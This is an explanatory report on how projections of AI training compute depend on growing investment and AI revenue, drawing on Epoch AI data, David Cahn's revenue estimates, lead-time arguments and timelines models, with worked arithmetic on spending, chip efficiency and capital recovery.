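# Continued investment and AI revenue as assumptions in projections of computing power

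## What is a projection of AI computing power, and where does money enter it?

A projection of AI computing power is an estimate of how much computation companies will use to build and run AI models in some future year. For most projections, researchers estimate how much computation went into each important past model, fit a growth rate to those estimates and extend it, often to 2030. The computation happens on specialised chips that somebody has to buy or rent, so a growth rate for computing power implies a growth rate for spending, even if the forecaster doesn't state one.

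### The basic terms

A company trains an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much. Using a finished model, which is called inference, takes further compute each time.

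Frontier models are the most compute-intensive models of their time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines them as models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released, so the threshold rises as newer models use more compute.

Most of the chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which together with Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is the money they spend on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put hyperscaler capex at $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion over the year. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it instead. The same chip can therefore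 appear in AI spending figures both as a hyperscaler's capex and as part of a laboratory's rental bill, so adding the two would count it twice.

### The observed line and its extension

Even the "observed" part of a projection consists of estimates, because few developers publish the compute behind their models. One common method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In Epoch AI's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, training took 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed roughly 10²⁶ operations. The run took 4 × 10²⁵, so they worked at about 40% of their peak.

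Fitting a line through many such estimates gives the historical growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts it at 4.1x a year since 2010 for the most notable models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives 4–5x a year over the same period. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated November 5, 2026), is 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. That range is wide when compounded. Over five years, 4x annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and 6x growth by nearly 7,800. The most recent part of the trend has the least data behind it, since public data on closed frontier models has been scarce since early 2025.

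A projection extends that line into the future. Epoch AI did this and estimated about 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest models of 2030. A forecaster who extended the 2020 trend in the same way would have predicted the largest run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. But a run in those years cost tens of millions of dollars, which a big technology company could easily afford. By 2025 the cost was reaching hundreds of millions, and the next few increases will multiply that larger amount.

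### The spending identity

The link between compute and money is a simple piece of bookkeeping. The compute of a training run equals the dollars spent on it times the operations each dollar buys. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

**growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar**

This relationship holds by definition for any period in which the three terms describe the same runs. Given a compute trend and how fast computing power per dollar improves, it can be used to calculate how much spending has to grow, though not to establish that spending will grow.

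According to Epoch AI's September 2025 figures, training compute grew 4–5x a year and the cost of training frontier models grew about 2.5x a year. If compute grew 4.5x, operations per dollar must have grown 4.5 ÷ 2.5 = 1.8x a year. Because these two factors multiply, we compare them on a logarithmic scale, where spending accounts for about 60% of the growth in compute.

The 2.5x figure derives from earlier work by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that costs have grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. It counts only electricity and the value the hardware loses during a training run, because the chips remain usable afterwards. By this measure GPT-4 cost $40 million, while buying the hardware cost an estimated $800 million. The smaller number is the right one for the identity because it varies with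 the hours of chip time a run uses, but someone still had to pay the larger sum up front. Neither number includes failed attempts, experiments or researchers' pay.

Growth of 1.8x a year is faster than the measured growth in chip price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware provides. In the September 2025 report, Epoch AI puts that growth at 1.3x a year, based on launch prices that are adjusted for inflation and include the server around each chip. Other things must explain the remaining factor of about 1.4x a year, which compounds to roughly fivefold over five years.

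Lower-precision arithmetic probably explains much of the gap. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and it processes shorter numbers faster. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Price-performance series often leave this out. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026), for instance, counts only 32-bit operations, although modern training typically uses shorter formats. Cottier and colleagues also measured hardware progress at 32 bits, and noted that changes of format would make the rate faster. Better utilisation helps too. A developer that raised its chips from 40% of peak speed to 60% would get 50% more compute for the same money. Companies that design their own chips may also contribute, because they avoid Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gave nearly six times as much performance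 per dollar as an H100 in late 2025, based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than a market price.

All of these gains eventually run out. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles the operations once, which covers a gap of 1.4x a year for about two years. Utilisation cannot pass 100%. If such gains stopped and hardware improved at 1.3x a year, spending would have to grow about 3.5x a year, instead of 2.5x, to keep compute growing at 4.5x.

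Much of the gap may also never have existed. Epoch AI's ranges are 4–5x for compute and 2–3x for cost, and dividing the low end of the first by the high end of the second gives 1.3x, which matches the measured rate. Newer figures also support this. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5x a year, and dividing 5x compute growth by that gives about 1.4x. The measured gain in chip performance per dollar since 2023 is now 1.49x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x, so hardware alone could account for all of that 1.4x. This newer measure adjusts for number format, so any gain from switching to shorter numbers would be additional.

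The periods behind these rates don't match, and the fit may be partly luck. Still, the shift between the two decompositions matters for anyone relying on the trend. Money accounted for about 60% of the growth in the older one and nearly 80% in the newer one.

Hardware improves unevenly. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. When performance per dollar rises as slowly as 6% a year, nearly all the growth in computing power has to come from larger budgets.

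### One run, one laboratory, the whole world

"AI compute is growing 4x a year" can refer to at least three different quantities, and they grow at different speeds.

Most long-range projections are of the compute used in a single training run, which is also the quantity discussed so far. Its latest growth rate is 5x a year.

A laboratory's total compute is its combined capacity for experiments, training and inference. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI calculates by comparing each chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of an H100. OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory to have disclosed its capacity over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of roughly 4x a year. Only about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute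 went to research and training, and most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a laboratory's total compute can grow quickly while its largest training run does not, or the other way round, depending on how the company uses its chips.

The world's installed capacity covers every AI chip in operation, whoever uses it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this capacity tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives growth of 2.6x over a year. The capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Two older figures still in circulation can confuse readers because they cover different chips and periods. Growth of 2.3x a year is for Nvidia chips only, since 2019, and 3.3x a year is for all major designers, since 2022.

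The identity can be applied to each quantity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year. Hyperscaler capex is a usable but imperfect proxy for the world's compute spending, and Epoch AI estimates that it is growing at a fairly steady 70% a year.

| Quantity | Growth in compute, per year | Growth in spending, per year | Implied growth in operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
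| One frontier training run | 5x | 3.5x | 1.4x |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4x | 3x | 1.3x |
| Newly sold capacity, worldwide | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.5x |

The last column hardly changes from row to row and is close to the measured gains in price-performance. The difference between 5x for a single run and 2.5x for the world comes almost entirely from how fast spending grows.

The computing power used in a single training run can grow faster than the world total only if the run takes a larger share of that total. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, and concluded that this share had room to grow. It cannot grow indefinitely, however. If the computing power used per run grows 4.5x a year, world capacity grows 2.3x a year, and runs stay the same length, the share roughly doubles each year and reaches about 70% after five years.

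Laboratories face a similar limit. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Within five years they hold about 80%. After that, a laboratory's compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Sustaining 4x growth would then require total AI capex, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually, even with better chips. A projected training run that looks affordable for one company can therefore depend, a few years out, on how much the whole industry can spend.

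### Growing spending and level spending

For a trend in AI computing power to continue, it is not enough for companies to keep spending; their spending has to grow by about the same factor each year. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on its largest training run this year. To stay on a trend in which compute grows 5x a year and cost grows 3.5x, it needs to spend $3.5 billion next year and over $12 billion the year after. If it spends another $1 billion each year instead, its runs will grow only as fast as operations per dollar improve. Increasing spending by the same amount each year is not enough either, because going from $1 billion to $3.5 billion is a factor of 3.5, while adding another $2.5 billion the following year is a factor of only 1.7.

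If spending stayed level, companies would still buy chips, better ones each year, and the installed stock would keep rising for some time. But its growth rate, the quantity being projected, would fall.

Spending can also grow faster than a projection assumes. Cottier and colleagues extended their 2.4x trend to a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027, and reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already expected runs close to that cost in 2024. Company budgets have since grown faster than 2.4x a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A forecaster who had applied 2.4x a year to the 2023 bill would have expected about $6 billion for the whole of 2026. The comparison is loose because the 2.4x rate described single training runs, not company budgets,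 but the gap is large enough that it would remain after a substantial correction.

### What the spending depends on

Compute can stay on trend only if spending multiplies every year. The money can come from revenue that AI already earns, or from companies, lenders and shareholders who expect revenue later. Epoch AI projects that compute will stay on trend "as long as investment keeps growing", and adds that investors can commit money long before the returns arrive. Expected revenue can therefore substitute for actual revenue, perhaps for years. How long is uncertain, and probably depends on whether each generation of models is worth more to customers than the last.

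That makes the argument partly circular. Better models justify more spending, the spending buys compute, and the compute helps to produce better models. If models disappoint, customers pay less than investors hoped, or credit becomes expensive, spending can slow, leaving less compute to improve the models and less reason to invest further.

Assumptions about money are separate from assumptions about engineering. In 2024 Epoch AI judged training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP technically feasible by 2030, after studying power, chip manufacturing, data and delays inside the computation itself. It did not fully analyze whether anyone would pay for them. The need for spending to get computing power is more or less a matter of arithmetic. But the assumption that revenue, or the expectation of it, will keep that spending growing fast enough is a claim about customers, lenders and shareholders, and it could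 turn out to be false even if chips and electricity are still plentiful.

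## What do the main projections assume about investment?

The investment assumption is that spending on AI computing will keep growing at the rate a projection requires. Some forecasters set it aside and estimate only what is physically possible, some argue that it will hold, and others run their projections with several different budgets. Two similar figures can therefore mean different things. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that companies could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, while *AI in 2030* projects that they would train one with 10²⁹ FLOP if current trends continue.

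### What power and chips would allow

The 2024 estimate comes from a feasibility analysis by Epoch AI, which asked whether it was physically possible for training compute to keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. Epoch AI picked four things that might prevent this growth, estimated how much of each a developer could obtain by 2030, and calculated the largest training run that each amount would allow.

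| Constraint | What a developer could use in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, on one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across linked US data centres | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
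| Latency | Limited by delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency matters because a model's layers have to run one after another, and so do successive batches of data. Past a certain size, a training run would take too long no matter how many chips it used.

The power estimate shows how the method works. Training Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it rises about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were drawing about 20 gigawatts at the time.

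Of the four constraints, the researchers expected power to bind first and chips second.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI said only that it was "at least plausible" that someone would buy one. Its researchers reasoned that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace even part of their labour would justify trillions in spending. They suggested that some evidence might persuade AI companies and their backers, such as a model like GPT-5 bringing in more than $20 billion within a year of its release.

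The physical estimates still depend on investment. The figures for chips and power rest largely on the expansion plans of chipmakers and electricity companies, which expand when they expect customers. In the statistical model behind the results, faster growth in chip production tends to go with faster growth in data-centre power, because the researchers assumed that investors who paid for one would pay for the other. If AI budgets stalled, suppliers would probably build less, and the physical limit would fall. The limit could also rise if buyers were prepared to pay for new power stations, which Epoch AI estimates could provide far more electricity with three to five years' notice. So the estimate that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible already includes part of the investment assumption, namely that suppliers will keep expecting demand to grow.

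### The case that investors will pay

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argued that the necessary investment would probably come, a question it had left open a year earlier. It considered the technical obstacles surmountable and investment the largest uncertainty.

The largest models of 2030 are projected to use about 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025. This multiple implies a starting point of 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used about five times that amount, so the increase from Grok 4 is only 200-fold. The cluster needed to train such a model would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. A single model's share of that cost would be in the billions.

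Epoch AI gives several reasons to think that companies will spend this much:

- The cost of training frontier models has been growing 2–3x a year, with no sign of slowing.
- The largest AI developers' revenues have also been growing 2–3x a year. If that continues, they will reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.
- Nvidia's share price in 2025 made sense only if its annual revenue was going to grow to about $200 billion, and its customers' customers would have to spend more than that on AI services.
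- AI that doubled workers' output on half of all remote-work tasks could add 7–10% to GDP.
- Chipmakers' and AI developers' spending plans fit the trend until 2028.

The spending plans are the firmest of these, but they cover only the earlier, cheaper years. If the cost of the largest cluster grows 2.5x a year, a $200 billion cluster in 2030 would follow one of about $32 billion in 2028. More than four-fifths of the $200 billion would be added after the period the plans cover, when continued investment depends on future revenue and on what investors believe about AI's value.

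Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*. Its parent company is one of the world's biggest buyers and makers of AI chips, and benefits if people expect growth to continue. Epoch AI states that the views in the report are the authors' own. The report's central figure of $200 billion also appears in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a separate work published four months earlier, which gives some reason to think that the commission did not shape the figure.

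### When is the feedback loop sound?

*AI in 2030* relies on a loop in which more compute improves models and better models attract money for more compute. This loop doesn't necessarily make the argument circular. A restaurant owner may use the profits of one restaurant to open a second, and then a third, and anyone who knows what a restaurant costs and earns can forecast how quickly the chain will grow.

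The AI version works in the same way if revenue keeps up with spending. At recent rates, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half. In that time, the cost of a training run rises about fourfold at the rates Epoch AI gave in 2025 (4.5x a year for compute and 2.5x for cost), or about sixfold at the November 2026 rates (5x and 3.5x). Revenue therefore has to grow four- to sixfold with each tenfold increase in compute. If it grows less, investors have to cover a gap that widens with every generation of models.

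*AI in 2030* gives the same range for revenue growth and cost growth, 2–3x a year, so its figures don't show whether revenue will keep up with costs. Over five years, the ratio of revenue to costs could rise or fall by a factor of nearly eight, depending on which one triples each year and which one doubles. Since the paper was published, revenue has sometimes grown far faster than 3x a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion.

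The first link, from compute to capabilities, has the best support. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation in models' scores, even though the models differ in design and data. The link from capabilities to revenue has weaker support. Epoch AI considers it more uncertain whether models will improve enough to justify the investment than whether they will improve.

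The reasoning becomes circular at one point. Epoch AI predicts the capabilities of 2030 on the condition that investment keeps growing, then gives those capabilities as a reason to expect investment to keep growing. This shows only that a future with growing investment is consistent, because the results may well justify the expense if companies keep spending. So is a future in which companies stop scaling up, models stop getting much better, and investors turn out to have been right to hold back. Epoch AI itself describes such a downturn, in which developers cut back on large training runs and earn their money by serving models not much better than the ones they already have.

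To judge which of these futures is more likely, a forecaster needs evidence that doesn't depend on the expectation that AI will keep growing, such as revenue from existing models or signed orders for chips. Share prices and spending plans are good evidence of what investors will do in the next year or two, but they already reflect that expectation, so they can't show that it is right.

The long historical trend is also independent of the loop, and it is probably Epoch AI's best argument. It has lasted through several changes in how companies build AI. But for most of that time, training runs were cheap enough that no company had to justify them to lenders or shareholders.

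### Three budgets instead of one

In May 2025, Epoch AI published a tool that projects how many notable AI models will exceed a given amount of training compute. It was meant to help regulators, since laws such as the EU AI Act use compute thresholds to decide which models get extra scrutiny. Because future investment is uncertain, the tool has three scenarios that show how the projection changes with spending.

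| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | What investors do | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | Finish the clusters under construction, then hold spending level, for example because AI progress disappoints | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | Keep increasing spending, as revenue grows at a similar pace | 235 | 2028 |
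| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Expect widespread automation and trillions in revenue within a decade | 528 | 2027 |

The scenarios also differ in how many models developers release, so money explains only part of the spread in the fourth column. Money has more influence on the size of the largest run. The conservative and aggressive budgets differ by a factor of 33, while Epoch AI put the uncertainty in hardware efficiency and in training time at a factor of 3 to 10.

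Epoch AI based the budgets on past trends, companies' announced plans and a survey of 13 of its staff. It then cut the median cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive one from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion, because it decided that all the projected models together would need too much electricity. The median is therefore not quite a pure extrapolation. It starts from a cluster of about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and grows 2.3x a year to reach $200 billion five years later. At 3x a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical trend, the cluster would cost over $700 billion. At 1.9x, the rate Epoch AI found for past growth in the purchase cost of AI clusters, it would cost about $75 billion. All three growth rates have some basis in past data, but after five years the highest result is almost ten times the lowest.

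So far the median looks about right. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. If operations per dollar improve by 1.3x to 1.5x a year, the cost of the largest data centre is growing 2.2x to 2.5x a year. The data cover only two years, and companies don't use a whole data centre for one training run, but they don't support the conservative scenario's early plateau.

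The scenarios include a very large rise in spending but no decline. In the aggressive scenario, the hardware for all the models could cost as much as $13 trillion by 2030, almost half of US GDP, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely. In the lowest scenario, spending levels off. The researchers left out a decline because they thought the 15-year trend and the infrastructure already planned were strong evidence against one. As a result, the tool doesn't show what a collapse in AI investment would do.

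### Investors who wait for results

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed in 2025 that investment would slow down because nobody knows what a much larger model would earn. Real investors are not putting in the $25 trillion that the economic model GATE implies the world should invest in AI immediately. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps ten times as much compute, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next tenfold increase.

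Each step takes longer than the last because larger investments fund projects that take longer to build. Edelman and Ho estimated these lead times, which they define as the time from planning a new model to deploying it.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
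| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrades to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment increases tenfold about four times, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Their rule that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time comes from this comparison.

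In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and Edelman and Ho estimated that the stock was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would be worth $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. But with accumulating delays, each 2.2x increase should take about four months longer than the one before, because 2.2x is about a third of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 16 and the third 20. On that schedule the trillion-dollar cluster takes nine to ten years, which is close to Edelman and Ho's estimate of about 2035.

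The result depends heavily on the rule, and the paper isn't entirely consistent about it. Its main estimate is a year for every tenfold increase, but it later gives the figure as eight months, with four months as a plausible alternative. At four months, the delay in this calculation shrinks from about four years to little more than one.

Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own forecast of a slowdown. If benchmarks become better at predicting a product's economic value, investors may not need to wait for it to earn money. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding, a government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but they expect it to affect a laboratory's total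 compute first, because the laboratory could keep its largest training runs growing 5x a year for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

The slowdown had not arrived by late 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI, which is well above 2.2x. One reason may be that AI laboratories can rent existing data centres instead of waiting for new ones. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 1's successor and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and which xAI was already running. Deals like this let one laboratory grow faster than new data centres are built, but they add nothing to the world's supply. The slowdown predicted from lead times may therefore still come, and lead times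 would matter more once the leading laboratories have taken most of the capacity that others are willing to give up.

### Compute growth in timelines models

Many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually called timelines, include a projection of compute. Some make the role of money explicit. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has four parts: projected investment in training, the compute that transformative AI would require, improvements in algorithms, and the availability and cost of computing power.

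Other models calculate spending from compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected the hardware behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within a few years. Dean started from the supply chain, estimating that chip production could grow 1.65x a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-speed memory, and that chips would become 1.35x more efficient each year. The world's stock of AI compute would therefore grow about 2.25x a year. The leading company would also increase its share of that stock, so its own compute would grow 3.4x a year. Dean then divided this growth by the expected gain in operations per dollar to find what the company would have to spend. This method assumes that investors will pay for all the chips that factories can make. Dean also projected that revenue would grow fast enough to cover the costs from 2026.

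Dean's spending figures for AI 2027, which is known for its fast timelines, were too low. Dean projected that worldwide spending on AI data centres would be $600 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same items. Dean also projected compute costs of $40 billion for the leading company in 2026, and OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion. The chip forecast was closer, at 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's count of chips sold was about 20 million.

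The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since become more cautious about compute. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) starts from the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. Simply extending the trend in time horizons would assume that compute and everything else driving it keep growing as before. The group thinks there is a significant chance that this growth will slow soon, as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment, energy and recruitment.

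AI Futures Project's new model has a median date of December 2031 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, about five years later than the earlier model. Only about one of those years comes from slower growth in the leading company's compute and workforce, and AI Futures Project doesn't separate the effect of investment from that of other limits on this growth. Another two come from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before such an AI exists. In most of the model's simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress.

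Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) doubt that software can compensate for compute in this way. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they treat improvements in algorithms as a product of spending on compute, and derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. If they are right, a mistake about investment carries over in full to the forecast of capabilities, whereas in the AI Futures Project's model much of it may not.

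### Epoch AI's view in 2026

In September 2025, *AI in 2030* called it fairly likely that investment would stay on trend until 2030. The closest thing to an update, a May 2026 newsletter by Josh You of Epoch AI, warned that nothing guaranteed rapid growth in AI capital expenditure after 2026. Sustained 4x growth at the leading laboratories would eventually require that expenditure to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

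The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. *AI in 2030* is mainly about the largest single training run, while the newsletter is about a laboratory's total compute, which has less room to grow. The newsletter puts the change within the next few years but gives no firm date, and it relies on estimates that Epoch AI calls more tentative than its usual data. But both kinds of growth eventually depend on the whole industry's spending, which is rising much more slowly than the laboratories' own. Hyperscalers' spending is growing about 1.7x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI's and, by Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, 4x for Anthropic's.

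## How much revenue would the spending need?

Estimates of what AI customers would have to pay to cover the cost of the data centres range from $650 billion to $2 trillion. Much of that spread arises because some estimates are for one year and others for the whole life of the chips, and because they allow for profit in different ways.

### Cahn's two doublings

David Cahn, a venture capital investor, has published a widely quoted estimate every year since 2023, at first on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn's *AI's $200B Question*, from September 2023, starts from a forecast that Nvidia would be selling AI chips at a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2023. Cahn assumed that the chips' owners would spend about as much on energy to run them as on the chips themselves, which brings the cost to $100 billion. He also assumed that the businesses using the chips would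 need a 50% margin, meaning that their costs are half their revenue, and so arrived at $200 billion in revenue.

With higher chip sales, the same steps gave $600 billion in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* (2024) and $840 billion in its *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (2025). By July 2026, the total had reached $1.5 trillion in Cahn's *AI’s $1.5T Question* (2026). The chip sales for 2024 and 2026 in this table are Cahn's totals divided by four.

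| Date | Nvidia's AI chip sales, yearly rate | After the first doubling | After the second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Cahn also adds up the revenue required for all the purchases since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and gets roughly $3 trillion. Halving that to undo the second doubling shows that companies have spent about $1.5 trillion on data centres in that time. By coincidence, the 2026 purchases alone also require $1.5 trillion in revenue.

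The multiplier has stayed at four, but the costs and profits it covers have changed. The first doubling covered energy in 2023, and energy, buildings and backup generators in 2024. In 2026 it covers the rest of the capital budget, which doesn't include electricity bills. The second doubling originally covered the profit of the business using the chips, and Cahn warned that the cloud company's profit would have to be added. In the 2026 version, a single 50% margin covers both the cloud company and the AI company.

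Cahn calls this "napkin math". As a cross-check, doubling the roughly $750 billion that hyperscalers are forecast to spend on data centres in 2026 also gives $1.5 trillion. Cahn expects the estimate based on Nvidia's sales to increasingly understate the revenue needed, because it leaves out chips that Google and others design for themselves and because the price of memory has soared.

### One year's purchases against one year's revenue

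Cahn describes the required sum as lifetime revenue, meaning everything the chips earn before their owners retire them. But the early essays compare it with AI revenue from a single year. In 2023 Cahn assumed yearly revenue of $1 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies. The total was $71 billion, and Cahn concluded that there was a shortfall of more than $125 billion. In 2024 the shortfall was $500 billion, although a chip bought that year could keep earning in 2025, 2026 and later.

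Cahn's comparison overstates the revenue needed now if spending is growing, and the faster the growth, the larger the overstatement. Suppose every chip earns evenly over five years. If companies spent the same amount each year, five years' worth of chips would be earning at once, each bringing in a fifth of its lifetime revenue, and the comparison would be exactly right. But when spending grows 1.7x a year, as the hyperscalers' does, the older purchases are much smaller than the latest ones, so customers would have to pay about $680 billion in 2026, less than half of the $1.5 trillion.

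The single margin is a cruder assumption. Google designs chips, runs data centres and sells its own models, while OpenAI rents most of its computing from companies that also want a profit. If a cloud company keeps 30% of what a laboratory pays it, and the laboratory keeps 50% of what customers pay, $750 billion of costs needs $2.1 trillion of revenue. A company that did all of this itself and kept 20% of its revenue would need about $940 billion. These margins are illustrative but not outlandish.

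Some income from AI also never appears as AI revenue. Meta (2026) reported $60.8 billion of revenue for the second quarter of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that AI was "accelerating our core business", which is mostly advertising. In remarks on the previous quarter, Meta (2026) described working to improve recommendations and ads with its newest models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from AI, but if it was even a fifth, AI would be adding over $10 billion a year, more than Cahn allowed for the whole company in 2023.

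This alone doesn't make the spending profitable. Meta's quarterly revenue rose by $13.3 billion, but its costs rose by $15 billion, and operating income fell 8%. Not all of those costs were for AI. Cahn concluded in 2025 that the earlier assumptions about the other big companies' AI revenue had probably been too generous.

### Recovering the cost year by year

A more careful method treats the purchase like a loan that the equipment has to repay in equal yearly instalments:

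**yearly payment = purchase cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

Here r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the number of years the equipment keeps earning. At a 10% cost of capital, each payment is 26.4% of the purchase cost over five years, or 40.2% over three.

Estimates of hyperscaler spending in 2026 range from about $670 billion to $770 billion. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives the lower figure, based on the four largest buyers' guidance, and Epoch AI gives the higher one. Spending of $740 billion would require revenue of about $195 billion a year if the assets last five years, or about $298 billion if they last three. Power and staff would add to these amounts.

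These figures are also too high for AI alone, since the roughly $200 billion Amazon plans to invest in 2026 includes robotics and satellites. Buildings also outlast chips. If half of the $740 billion went on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, and half on chips and servers that last five, the yearly payment would fall from $195 billion to about $141 billion.

Revenue must also cover purchases from earlier years. Zeoli puts the four largest buyers' spending at about $230 billion in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025. Spread over five years, those purchases need roughly $61 billion and $100 billion a year in revenue. Adding the $195 billion a year for 2026 purchases brings the total to $356 billion a year. If spending grows another 1.7x in 2027, the total rises to about $690 billion a year.

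If spending instead stays at $740 billion a year, the total still rises, because each year's purchases add $195 billion before older purchases drop out of it. It reaches about $976 billion a year in 2030. Companies that stopped increasing their budgets in 2026 would therefore need far more revenue for several years afterwards, while their computing capacity grew more slowly than before.

If chips last three years, level spending would eventually need slightly less revenue, about $893 billion a year, because the owners get their money back sooner and pay less in financing costs. But this doesn't help the owners, since they have only three years' worth of working chips to earn that revenue with.

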